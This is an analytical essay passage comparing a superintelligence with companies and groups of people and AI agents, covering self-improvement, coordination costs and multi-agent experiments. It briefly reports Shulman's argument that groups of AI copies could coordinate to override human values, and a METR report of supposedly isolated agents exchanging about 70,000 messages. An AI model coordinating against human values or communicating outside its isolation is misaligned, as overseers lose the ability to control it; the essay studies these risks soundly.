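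A calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose ten thousand specialists each know a thousand facts that nobody else knows, and a discovery requires someone to notice that two of these facts belong together. There are about fifty trillion pairs of facts, but only five billion of them, or one in ten thousand, are pairs that one person knows. If the discovery requires three facts, the share falls to one in a hundred million. When the facts are spread across several people, somebody has to mention the right fact to the right person without knowing in advance that it is important.

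Real specialists do better than this, because their knowledge overlaps and because textbooks and conferences bring related facts together. A large mind would also need a good way to search its knowledge, since it could have all the facts and still miss the connection between them. But it could combine two facts without first describing either in words.

Chollet objected that a mind with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky replied for MIRI that this reasoning would also show that humans cannot be much smarter than chimpanzees. He inferred from the growth of our ancestors' brains over the last few million years that extra brain tissue brought increasing returns during that time. But this evidence only covers brains up to human size, and returns may fall long before a mind is the size of a warehouse.

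Distance, at least, would not slow down a mind of that size. The fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second, so they take about a thousandth of a second to cross a brain. Light crosses a 100-metre hall in about a three-thousandth of that time. A mind spread over several continents would lose this advantage, because light takes almost 0.07 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth.

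*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* replies to Muehlhauser that an organisation includes its computers, so its thinking is not confined to skulls either. This is true of its calculations, but if the staff make the decisions, they still have to read the results and discuss them in words. If the computers make the decisions, the organisation is no longer a good example of what a group of people can do.

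### Changing its own basic methods

Nearly all of a company's intelligence is in its employees, and it cannot redesign their brains. It can retrain or reorganise them, but Arbital claims attempts to improve how a company thinks tend to produce bureaucracy instead. Very few companies even run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. Yudkowsky suspects this is because the results embarrass overconfident managers. A machine could change its own thinking at a much lower level. If it found a better way to store memories, for example, everything it did afterwards would benefit, including its search for the next improvement.

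Being able to change a program does not mean knowing how to improve it. A modern neural network consists of billions of numbers set by training, and a network with access to its own numbers might understand them no better than its designers do. It could still work as AI researchers do, by building a new version, testing it and keeping it if it works. Any advantage over people would then come mainly from doing this research faster or better, rather than from having access to its own numbers.

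Organisations also try to improve their thinking by buying computers, hiring analysts and paying for AI research. Chollet went further and argued that civilisation has long been improving its own problem-solving, with roughly linear progress. Yudkowsky objected that the world economy has grown exponentially, and that feedback loops, which include nuclear explosions, differ enormously in speed. Grace concludes more cautiously from this difference that anyone who predicts rapid self-improvement needs evidence that its feedback loop is fast. Thorstad, a philosopher, lists Bostrom and David Chalmers among those who have defended the prediction at length, and reports that a nontrivial minority of AI researchers endorse it.

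The outcome depends on whether ability grows faster than difficulty. Suppose each new version of a machine does research *r* times as fast as the last, and the next improvement takes *d* times as much work. Each round then takes *d*/*r* times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, *d* is 1.5 and the first round takes a year, the second takes nine months and all later rounds finish within four years of the start, unless the machine reaches some physical limit. If *d* is 3 instead, the first three rounds take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. For a company whose employees do not get cleverer, *r* stays close to 1 unless it hires more people or buys better tools. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a machine could gain more from each improvement, but the eighteenfold rise in the research needed to sustain Moore's law shows that improvements can also get much harder.

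### Ten thousand physicists and the level 10 problem

Quality superintelligence concerns which problems a mind can solve, while the advantages above concern how a mind is built. In AISafety.info's example of the ten thousand average physicists, general relativity is a single idea that hardly any of them could have. If each physicist had a one-in-a-million chance of having it in a given year, the group would have about a 1% chance each year and would need about a century on average. If each physicist's chance were zero, adding more physicists would not help.

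General relativity may have required one exceptional mind, or it could have been a series of smaller discoveries, each within reach of someone in a group of average physicists. The history doesn't fit either account perfectly. Einstein worked on the theory for about eight years, and his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, introduced him to the geometry he needed. Breaking the problem into the right steps may have been the hard part. If Einstein alone could see that gravity was a question about geometry, the group would not have known which mathematician to ask.

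The thought experiment also excludes the best people by assumption. Ten thousand physicists chosen at random would include about one from the top ten-thousandth of the profession. Real scientific communities include such people, and the physics community did find general relativity, because it included Einstein.

Grace describes a hypothetical case in which several people can solve mathematical problems of level 9 but nobody can solve one of level 10, so human society as a whole cannot solve one either. The first machine to do so would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, yet better than all of society at this task.

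This conclusion assumes that a level 10 problem does not break into level 9 parts. If it does, society can solve it by dividing the work, and the machine has only done alone what a team could have done. The case also leaves out changes in difficulty over time. Mathematicians make hard problems easier by building theories that others can use, so a level 10 problem in one century may be a level 9 problem in the next. Once the machine publishes its solution, people may be able to follow it and use its method themselves.

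Grace uses the Manhattan Project to argue that a slightly superhuman machine would usually achieve much less than a society. The project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed a hundred thousand people for several years. John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century, worked on it, but it still needed all that labor. If it took 300,000 person-years, a machine that did the work of two people would need 150,000 years, and one that worked at a thousand times human speed would still need 300 years. These figures somewhat overstate the amount of thinking involved, because most of those people built and ran factories.

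Whether a machine barely better than the best person could surpass society depends on the task. If the task requires a single step that nobody can take, the machine could surpass society at once. If it requires a vast number of steps that ordinary experts can take, the machine would need great speed or many copies. Yudkowsky suggests that corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing an airliner, and that companies are often worse at strategy than their own chief executives. He gives no measurements, and a company's strategy also depends on market research and engineering estimates that its chief executive could not produce alone.

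AlphaGo Zero is the clearest real case of one system overtaking a whole society's accumulated skill. People had studied Go for many centuries and kept records of their best games. In 2017, DeepMind's program started with only the rules, played against itself for three days, and became far better than any human. Yudkowsky told Chollet that he saw no strong reason why a more general AI could not overtake human science in the same way. One reason for doubt is that a Go program can play millions of games inside a computer and learn immediately who won, while a scientist testing a drug has to wait to see how it affects patients. Still, the result refutes the general claim that no single system can get much further than civilisation at anything civilisation has worked on.

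### People acting out a greater mind

A commenter on AISafety.info's article objected that a sufficiently clever organisation could do more than work in parallel. If many people each did a small part of a greater mind's work, the group would think that mind's thoughts. In principle this must be possible for any mind that runs on a computer, because a person with pencil and paper can carry out every step of a program.

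A single specialised AI chip can do about 10^15 simple calculations a second. If a person needs ten seconds for each calculation, eight billion people working without a break could do 800 million a second. They would need about two weeks to reproduce one second of the chip's work, and more than three thousand years to reproduce one day.

This estimate assumes that everyone always has something to do, but many steps have to wait for others to finish. Suppose a program writes its answer one word at a time, and each word takes a hundred steps that must be done in order. If each step takes the group an hour, including the time to pass on the papers, each word takes about four days. A 300-word answer takes almost three and a half years, however many people help.

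The group would also need to know the steps. Unless it could copy a machine that someone had already built, it would first have to design a mind greater than its own, which is the problem it was supposed to solve. It might also produce an answer that no one taking part understood. The objection does show that a group of people could, in principle, do what a quality superintelligence does. Bostrom's definition allows for this because it refers to what humans cannot do in practice.

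### Estimates and plans that nobody can improve

Yudkowsky also proposes a way to recognise a superintelligence without knowing how it works. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient in a field, relative to an observer, if it never makes a real error there that the observer could systematically predict.

**Epistemic efficiency** means that an agent's error, the true value *X* minus its estimate *E*, averages zero given everything an observer knows. A superintelligence may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but we should not be able to tell in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could notice the same thing and correct the estimate. The nearest existing example is the short-term price of a heavily traded share. The price may fall sharply next month, but hardly anyone can reliably predict that it will.

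An agent has **instrumental efficiency** relative to an observer if its strategy serves its own goals at least as well as any strategy the observer can think of. Suppose someone predicts that an efficient machine that wants as many paperclips as possible will follow a certain plan. If we can think of a plan that produces more paperclips, we should expect the machine not to follow the first plan, unless ours has a flaw we have missed.

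Companies are not close to efficient, even though their share prices are. Arbital observes that a company's share price often rises as soon as it fires its chief executive or drops a policy that many investors already considered a mistake. Investors who think a share is overpriced can profit by betting against it, which pushes the price down, but they usually have no similar way to correct bad management, so it can last for years. People can therefore often see a better plan than the one a company is following.

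A commenter on AI Impacts' article on coordinated human action repeats this argument and concludes that companies are not superintelligences. The reply agrees that companies are not efficient compared with the best human institutions, such as markets, and that they do not show how dangerous a superintelligence could get. But it adds that efficiency is relative, and that there may be historical cases, useful to anyone who wants to control AI, in which people tried to restrain an institution that later became efficient relative to them.

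The reply follows from the definition. Arbital itself says that an ordinary person should treat a modern chess program as efficient, while a grandmaster with hours to think may still find a better move. Similarly, a bank may be efficient at pricing loans relative to its customers but not relative to a rival bank. However, the reply includes no historical case, and the gap is likely to be small wherever the people imposing the restraints can hire staff as able as the institution's own.

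The original argument also has a gap. Arbital says that an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every field is almost surely superintelligent. This makes efficiency a sufficient condition for superintelligence, but it must also be a necessary one if companies are to be ruled out because they lack it. A machine could outperform every large team of experts and still make an occasional mistake that someone predicts. It would still be superintelligent by the standard of Genewein and colleagues.

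One commenter on the Arbital page tried to prove that a superintelligence must be efficient. If it corrects every bias it knows of and is better than humans at predicting its own errors, then humans cannot predict an error that it has left uncorrected. But a machine with limited time may not check every estimate, so the proof works only for errors it has looked for. Another commenter argued that the safety problem does not change fundamentally when a machine becomes better than humans in every way, since it could be dangerous well before that. Yudkowsky's test shows that companies are far from the most capable systems we can imagine, but it is much less useful for judging which systems are dangerous.

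### Ability that comes from culture

Comparing one mind with a group may mislead if individual minds owe most of their ability to the group. Chollet argued that human intelligence is largely outside our brains, in books, tools, mathematics and other people. Children raised without human company do not develop normal language, and a gifted person ten thousand years ago would never have learned to read. He inferred that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a clever person today.

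Grace makes a similar argument with two imaginary people. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average person in modern America, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do more because he benefits from earlier people's discoveries and lives among millions who cooperate. A machine only as intelligent as a person, without access to any of this, would therefore probably achieve about as little as Alice.

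But a machine could start with what humanity has already written down, and Grace thinks that AI systems will probably be better than people at extracting information from it. They may still lack knowledge that people pick up by living and working together, or that is built into equipment. A factory owner, for example, benefits from the designers' knowledge without being able to write it down. A machine's power would also depend on whether people employ it, listen to it and let it own things.

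Chollet and Grace point out that the most intelligent people do not rule the world. According to Grace, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Yudkowsky replied to Chollet in the MIRI essay that differences between humans are too small to show what a very different mind could do. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times as large as other people's, and it had no complex faculty that theirs lacked. If a new faculty required ten separate genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for evolution to refine the faculty.

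Grace disputes that human differences are small. She estimates that the best human chess players are about 2,000 Elo rating points above the worst, and that amateurs are roughly 400 to 2,800 points above random play. Nobody has a comparable scale for science or politics, so neither argument settles how much power more intelligence would bring.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) separates two assumptions in definitions of artificial general intelligence. One is that only individuals can be intelligent, which Bostrom rejects. The other is that researchers should measure intelligence by testing individuals in isolation. Most tests of AI do this, although people and machines normally work among others. The paper treats both assumptions as choices about what is worth building and measuring, which technical arguments alone cannot settle.

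A comparison between a machine and a group should probably give both the same library, tools and opportunity to ask others for help. A machine trained on human writing has already received much of what culture gives to people. The dependence of intelligence on society therefore explains where the machine's ability came from but does not limit how far it can go. Humans have always depended on their environment too, and still became far more capable than chimpanzees.

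### Where little room remains above people

People already do some tasks nearly as well as any mind could. Grace calls the remaining room for improvement "headroom". A perfect player cannot beat a careful human at noughts and crosses. Forks are perhaps 95% as good as they could be, so even a brilliant designer could add little to their value.

Some difficult tasks also leave little room for improvement. Weather is chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's conditions grow rapidly in the forecast. If the error doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend a useful forecast by only about twenty days. A more intelligent forecaster could design better instruments and models, but could not remove this limit. Another example, from Grace, is mathematical problems that quickly become impossible to compute.

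Grace nevertheless guesses that there is generally a lot of room to outperform humans, especially where people use inefficient methods. Humans can keep only a few digits in mind, so it was predictable that calculators would beat them at arithmetic. The size of the gap also depends on the tools people have. She wrote that an AI that makes pictures would be much faster than a human artist of 2015, but hardly faster than one of late 2022 who used an image generator.

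Yudkowsky warns that having a limit does not make something harmless. A supernova's heat is finite but would still kill anyone nearby. Limits on intelligence are reassuring only if they are close to what people can already do at the tasks that matter.

In competition, the value of an ability also depends on what the opponent can do. Grace imagines incredible AI prosecutors facing equally incredible AI defence lawyers, so that trials turn out much as before. But if only one side had such a lawyer, even a modest advantage could decide many cases.

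## Whether groups of AI systems pay the same coordination costs

A superintelligence may be a group rather than a single mind if it can run as thousands of copies, and the limits of human groups might then apply to it. Richard Ngo (2020) argued in *AGIs as collectives* that there is a reasonably high chance that researchers will train AGI in a setting with many agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own to reach a goal. The abilities of a large group of agents would then matter as well as the intelligence of each one. If the agents cooperate, the group will be able to do more than any of its members, and it may be useful to treat the group as one AGI. Ngo suggested viewing humanity in the same way.

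How much a group of AI systems could do depends on how much it loses to coordination. Human groups spend time on training, messages and waiting, and they lose more to conflicts of interest and shared mistakes. AI agents may avoid some of these losses but not others.

### From human-level systems to a superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues treat groups of AI systems as one of four routes from AGI to ASI. They estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years of this would multiply it by ten billion, so for every AI instance that can run today, there could be more instances than there are people on Earth. They stress that these trends may not last.

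Running more instances does not make any of them more intelligent. A group of instances could still solve harder problems by dividing them up, as a research institution handles questions that span more fields than one person can master. Designers could build such a group, for instance as a fully automated corporation, or it could grow out of a market in which agents trade services.

Copies alone would probably not meet Genewein's standard for ASI, which is to outperform, in about one year, tens of thousands of experts working for ten. If 20,000 human-level instances coordinate as well as the same number of experts and think no faster, they will also need ten years. Adding copies speeds up only work that can be divided, so if sequential steps took up more than a tenth of those ten years, no number of copies could finish in one. Instances that think ten times as fast could, except where they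 have to wait for experiments. Genewein and colleagues imagine combining more copies with faster thinking, with millions or billions of instances that each run orders of magnitude faster than now.

They also list seven things that might slow the move from AGI to ASI:

- a shortage of training data
- growing demand for money and natural resources
- the limits of neural networks
- research that gets harder
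- AI systems that cannot form new concepts
- a lack of good tests for superhuman ability
- a deliberate slowdown

Genewein and colleagues mention coordination costs only in passing, when they say that a group with a fixed budget eventually suffers more friction as it grows. They present groups as a possible way around the limits of individual systems, but leave open whether copies of one model can achieve more together than separately. They also note that today's groups of agents often gain from working in parallel, not from specialising. If that remains true, a huge group of copies would do as much work as a large organisation but produce few ideas that one copy would not have had.

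### What copying, sharing and pausing remove

There are good reasons to expect lower coordination costs among AI agents. Anyone who runs a program can copy it exactly, including its memory, so adding agents requires no hiring or training. In Brooks's example of a late project, training two newcomers used up the time they saved. If the programmers were AI agents, two copies could start at once. The team of five could then do ten person-months of work in the last two months, when only nine are needed, so the project could finish on time. The team would still have to divide up the job again and test how the parts fit together, and it would have one spare person-month for this.

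Copying also adds no skill that the group lacked. Fifty copies of a search rule that gets stuck at some point will all get stuck there. Thompson objected to the clones in Hong and Page's theorem, which seem artificial as an assumption about people, but they are a practical problem for a company that runs copies of an AI agent.

Once copies of a model start doing different work, each learns things the others don't know. People can pass on what they learn only by teaching or writing, which takes everyone's time. According to Genewein and colleagues, copies of the same model could instead share their learning by averaging the changes that experience makes to their internal numbers. The group would then have to learn each lesson only once.

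This works only if the instances are alike, which limits how far they can specialise. Genewein and colleagues also warn that records of another agent's decisions do not always contain enough for a system to learn to decide for itself. A false lesson would spread as quickly as a true one, so somebody has to check lessons before sharing them. Most current models stop learning in this way after training. Agents in use today mostly share notes, which each agent still has to read.

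AI systems read very fast. If 10,000 employees each sent their director a 500-word report, the director would need about eight weeks to read them at 250 words a minute. A model that reads a 100,000-word book in five seconds would need about four minutes. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee, which would make deep hierarchies less necessary. In Williamson's model, a company with fewer levels also loses less of what its managers intend.

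But an agent may not be able to use every report it reads. The reports total five million words, which may not fit into a model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The model would then have to work from summaries, which lose details much as middle managers do. And if all 10,000 agents read all the reports, the group reads 50 billion words. The work still grows with the number of pairs of agents, and by Gunther's scalability law, cutting the work per update a hundredfold raises the best group size only about tenfold.

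An operator can also pause an idle agent and restart it months later with its memory intact. A company pays its staff while they wait for a colleague, and if it dismisses them it loses what they know. The operator can use 31 agents for one job and 3,000 for the next, with no department heads to resist losing staff. If an agent picks up a mistaken belief, the operator can restore an earlier copy. However, pausing agents saves money but not time. A job with forty sequential steps takes just as long when the idle agents are paused. A restarted agent also has to catch up on what changed in the project while it was stopped.

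An AI agent's contribution is easier to trace than a human worker's. Holmström's problem with shared rewards arises because an employer can observe only the team's total output. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, points out that operators can record every instruction, message and use of a tool. Somebody still has to review these records and judge whether the work was good.

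### Copies that would sacrifice themselves

Copying could also reduce the losses from conflicting interests. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered software emulations of human brains, which would be easy to duplicate and whose copies would then develop differently. He argued that evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), Shulman made the same argument about intelligent programs in general and compared these groups to social insects.

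In an entry on the forum LessWrong's wiki, Alex Altair and Kaj Sotala attribute most of the superorganisms' advantages to the ease of duplicating members and preserving those with useful traits. A copy facing deletion may have less reason to resist than a person asked to die for a company, because thousands of nearly identical copies may survive it. A group whose members accept this can reassign, replace or delete them whenever that helps its work, and would presumably outcompete groups whose members object.

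Shulman thought that such groups could be more likely to override human values, because they would be more capable and better coordinated, but that they could also help solve global coordination problems. His argument concerns what competition would favour if willing groups existed, and does not show that copies would be willing. Their willingness depends on whether they still want the same things after their experiences diverge. Even a perfectly loyal group would have to keep its members informed and wait for work that must be done in sequence.

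### What small teams gain and lose

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small groups on six kinds of task. The agents ran on nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5. Kim and colleagues tested each model alone and in four kinds of group:

- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together.
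- **Centralised:** a coordinator hands out the work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** all the agents discuss the task with each other.
- **Hybrid:** there is a coordinator, but the agents can also talk to each other directly.

The main experiments used up to four agents and covered 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task. The table gives the average success rates of single agents and centralised groups.

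| Task | One agent | Centralised group | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | −50.3% |

The financial tasks split up naturally. One agent can read news about regulation while another goes through a company's filings and a third looks at its operations, and the coordinator combines what they find. The planning tasks were harder to divide usefully. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the wall. A group assigned the recipe, the inventory and the building to different agents, although looking up a recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. All four kinds of group did worse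 than a single agent at planning, with success rates from 17% for independent groups to 35% for hybrid ones.

These agents had no reason to shirk, so the losses presumably came from dividing the work badly and from the effort of communicating. They are strong evidence that AI groups still have coordination costs, but don't establish a limit on what such groups can do, because a group can always leave a serial task to one member and do about as well as that member would alone. The experiment fixed each group's structure in advance. Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model that picked the best structure in 87% of held-out test cases, so an operator could avoid many of these losses by choosing well.

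A fair comparison would give the group and the single agent the same amount of computing. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. But hybrid groups succeeded about as often as single agents (45% against 47%) with only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens, which is possible only if they used almost five times as many tokens. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore come from extra computing. The losses in planning are more striking if the groups had more computing.

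The independent groups were also weaker than they needed to be, because the program that joined their answers did not compare them or take a vote. These groups therefore could not benefit from several attempts at the same problem, and their poor results are weak evidence of how a group would perform if it made many attempts and kept the best.

Kim and colleagues found that groups tended not to help on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The statistical support is mixed. The threshold correctly predicted the result for 94% of the combinations of model and task in software repair and command-line work, but the effect is no longer statistically significant after a correction for having only six kinds of task. If the pattern is real, better models will shift the benefit of groups to harder tasks, where even a better model often fails alone, rather than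 eliminate it.

In a smaller experiment with up to nine agents, an older Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven, and a stronger one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, stopped improving at a smaller group size. Communication grew faster than group size, with the number of steps a group took rising as group size to the power of about 1.7. The fitted curve predicts 157 steps for ten agents, compared with a total of 72 for ten agents working alone. Kim and colleagues conclude that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little capacity for its own reasoning once there are more than three or four agents. But Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, which is hard to reconcile with a firm limit of three or four.

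### Counting tokens in larger teams

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had groups of up to 32 agents develop eight web applications, including an online shop and a birthday reminder. The agents had fixed roles, such as product manager and engineer, and only their number varied. The number of tokens per agent fell as the group grew to around eight agents, then rose. Wu and colleagues conclude that about eight agents is the most efficient size.

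This does not follow, because every group was building the same application. Suppose the job takes 640,000 tokens however many agents share it, and coordination adds 10,000 times the square of the number of agents. One agent then uses 650,000 tokens. Eight agents use 1.28 million, or 160,000 each, the lowest possible figure per agent. Thirty-two agents use 10.88 million, or 340,000 each. The group of eight, supposedly the most efficient, uses about twice as many tokens as a single agent to build the same application. In the actual experiment, total token use also kept rising with the number of agents.

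The rise in tokens per agent beyond eight agents is more informative, because it means that total token use grew faster than the number of agents, as Brooks would have expected. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025), which uses the growth of firms as a guide to the growth of agent systems, recommends a better comparison, between two systems that differ by one agent, to see whether the extra agent's benefit exceeds the overhead it adds. This requires a measure of the quality of the work, which token counts do not provide.

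Wu and colleagues then tested an arrangement based on Brooks's surgical team, in which a coordinator assigns work to specialists and limits the messages between them. It produced work of competitive quality with a similar number of tokens but was slower than other systems, a weakness it shares with human hierarchies.

### The cost of passing on context

Liu argues that AI agents face a coordination cost that is much smaller among people. Human colleagues share experience and unwritten knowledge and can correct each other informally. An agent that receives a task from another knows only what the other has written down or stored for it. Liu adapts Coase's idea of the cost of using a market and calls the effort of making such information usable "contextual transaction cost". It includes the tokens and time a handover takes, details left out of summaries, gradual changes of meaning, and the work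 of checking.

Exact copies of an AI system avoid some coordination costs because they have the same history up to the point of copying. These costs return as the copies take on different roles. They are highest in groups whose members use different models or have learned different things, which are also the groups that would gain most from specialisation.

Liu simulated seven ways of organising agents on 8,000 invented tasks. Committees, hierarchies and pipelines, in which each agent passes its work to the next, did worse than a single agent. Groups with a shared memory and groups that adapted their structure to the task did better. But Liu also chose how features such as complexity and interdependence would affect costs and benefits, so the simulation shows what follows from these assumptions without testing them.

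Liu also ran real agents on software repair, legal review and similar tasks. With commercial models, tested in only 12 runs per arrangement, single agents scored 92.0 for quality and succeeded every time. Groups with a shared memory scored 94.1, but their efficiency score, which accounts for costs, was 45.1, compared with 81.4 for single agents. These tasks were evidently too easy to show much benefit from a group. With weaker open-source models, pipelines raised quality from 68.6 to 76.2, which fits Kim's finding that groups help most when a single agent often fails. But each arrangement had only eight runs, and the pipeline succeeded in just one more than the single agent.

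### Mistakes that copies share

Exact copies of a model have the same training, so they probably share many blind spots. How much this limits the benefit of a majority vote depends on the pattern of their mistakes. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. If it has a 60% chance of being right on every question, and each attempt is independent, the majority of a large group of copies will almost always be right, as with Condorcet's jurors. If it always gets the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong, the majority will also be right 60% of the time. In an intermediate case, the model is right 90% of the time on two-thirds of the questions and never on the others. It still averages 60%, and a vote raises this only to about 67%.

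More copies would not help with the remaining third, even if the group could perfectly recognise a correct answer, because no copy ever proposes one. If the copies all give the same wrong answer, their agreement may look like confirmation.

Liu warns that five agents with the same model, instructions and sources may be less diverse than two agents with different models and separate evidence. In Liu's simulation, when agents debated in ordinary language, a single agent was more efficient than any larger group, at every level of error correlation. More structured communication allowed efficient groups of five to ten agents. Liu chose the correlation levels rather than measuring them in real models, so the figures only illustrate the argument.

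Using different models is an obvious way to reduce shared mistakes, but it can make a group perform worse. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed groups on web research. Centralised mixed groups did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than groups made up only of the stronger model. Decentralised ones did 2 points better, which Kim and colleagues mostly attribute to the stronger model. As in human groups, a weaker member has to add something different enough to be worth including. Thirteen groups doing one kind of task are too few to show how often that happens with AI.

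Checking can help even when the models are alike. Single agents failed to use information they already had in roughly 16 to 25% of cases, and a coordinator reduced this to 8%. Kim and colleagues also report that errors multiplied 17.2 times in independent groups but only 4.4 times in centralised ones. These multipliers estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. The groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

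The best checks do not depend on another copy's judgment. A program that crashes has a fault even if every copy approved it. A test is a less independent check if the same model wrote both the test and the program, since it may have overlooked the same case in both.

### Two million agents with little to say to each other

Large numbers of AI agents do not seem to achieve much without organisation. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li et al., 2026) studied MoltBook, a social media site where over two million AI agents write posts and comments, by posting 2,158 very hard exam questions and waiting for the agents to respond. Two models that often power these agents answered 7.0% and 15.7% correctly on their own. On MoltBook, a comment contained the right answer for only four questions (0.19%), and the discussion as a whole reached it for three.

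The main reason is that 98.4% of the questions received no comments. On the 35 that did, the two models working alone got five and seven right, so the difference was only a few questions. Most of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and often just offered praise. Li and colleagues then removed any answers from the comments and gave the rest to nine models as background. Three models did better with the comments than without them, five did worse and one did the same.

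Easier tasks also went mostly unanswered. Li and colleagues posted 103 school-level maths problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments, so an agent had to combine them. Only ten of these posts received comments from other agents. Twelve of those comments were attempts to solve the problem, and 11 were correct. In another test, agents only had to continue a sequence of numbers. Thirty-five of the 50 posts received no replies, and only six of the 17 comments on the others gave the right number.

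The experiment refutes the idea that a large enough crowd of capable agents will become collectively intelligent on its own. But it provides little evidence about coordination costs, because the agents hardly ever tried to coordinate. Nobody had assigned them the problems or given them a reason to solve them. A human company would not get much done either if it waited for people to volunteer for its work. An organisation that divided the same problems among a thousand agents and combined their answers might do far better, or might run into the costs that Kim and colleagues found in small groups.

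### One large port and 70,000 messages

Agents can do a great deal of work when someone organises them. Genewein and colleagues cite the conversion of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner reported in July 2026 that the port covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, with about 50 workflows and one engineer. The programmers in Joel Aron's study who interacted least produced 10,000 instructions a year. At that rate, the port would take one person more than fifty years, although converting a program is easier than designing a new one.

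The port shows high throughput but not how throughput depends on the number of agents. Measuring that would require repeating the port with five workflows and with 500. A port also suits a group unusually well. The old program is already divided into parts and fixes what each part must do, so the agents start with many decisions that took people years to make. They can also compare the new program's behaviour with the old one's, which makes mistakes easier to find.

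Agents may also communicate a great deal when nobody intends them to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 60 per agent. It is unclear from this count how many of the messages and files were useful, or whether 1,200 agents achieved more than a hundred would have.

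## Whether a company or a society has goals of its own

A group can get a lot done without wanting anything. A market supplies a city with bread, although no baker, miller or shopkeeper is trying to feed the whole city. A bread company seems different, because people say it wants to expand or intends to close a factory. If such statements are more than shorthand for what some managers want, the company is a group agent, with judgements and goals of its own.

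### Crowds, strikes and firms

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defended the idea that such agents exist in their book *Group Agency* (2011). List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the argument to machines. He counts something as an agent if it meets three conditions:

- It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals.
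- It can act on its surroundings to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs.

A company could meet these conditions through its records, its plans and its staff, as Kuipers argued of a similar definition. The pedestrians on a street do not meet them as a group. Each has beliefs and goals, but supposing that the crowd also has a goal explains nothing more about their movements. List also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, even if they share some intentions.

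He argues that group agents are real because social scientists cannot make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents. If we need to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, he says, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property, just as physicists have reason to believe in gravity.

Not everyone accepts that companies have goals of their own. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, traces the dispute back to French, who argued that a corporation's organisation chart and decision rules turn the intentions of individuals into a corporate decision. Velasquez replied that actions always begin with members. In his view, only people have conscious minds in which intentions reside, so saying that a company intends something is an analogy or a legal convention. List's argument from explanatory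 usefulness may not persuade him, since an analogy can also help explain behaviour.

For a comparison with AI, however, this objection matters less than it seems. Nobody has shown that AI systems are conscious, so Velasquez's standard could deny goals to machines too. A machine that reliably steers towards a harmful outcome is dangerous whether or not it has intentions in his sense. A more damaging possibility is that a company's judgements are simply those of most of its members, in which case a group agent would be nothing more than its members taken together.

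### Three votes that do not fit together

Suppose three directors are considering a new product. They agree that the company should launch it only if customers want it (P) and the factory can make it cheaply enough (Q).

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority's are not, because the majority accepts P, accepts Q, and rejects "P and Q". Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. An ordinary board can produce it. If every director decided on P and Q by separate coin tosses, the majority would contradict itself in this way about 9% of the time on a board of three, and about 25% on a very large board.

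A cleverer voting rule will not solve the problem in general. Suppose a group wants a procedure that can handle any combination of consistent individual views, counts all members equally, and settles each claim only by what members think of that claim, using the same rule for every claim. List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002) that, for claims connected like P, Q and "P and Q", no such procedure always gives complete and consistent answers. A group that wants to stay consistent must therefore drop at least one of these conditions or leave some claims undecided.

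The company can stop counting members equally and let Ann decide everything. It will then be as consistent as Ann is, but its judgements will be hers.

A company can avoid contradicting itself by leaving some questions unanswered. Suppose it takes a position only when more than two thirds of its directors agree. If more than two thirds accept P and more than two thirds accept Q, then more than one third must accept both. Fewer than two thirds can then reject the combination, so the company cannot accept P and Q separately but reject them together. But with three directors, "more than two thirds" means all of them, and this board would have no position on any of the three claims. The threshold also rises with the number of premises, so a decision that depends on ten premises needs a majority of more than ten elevenths.

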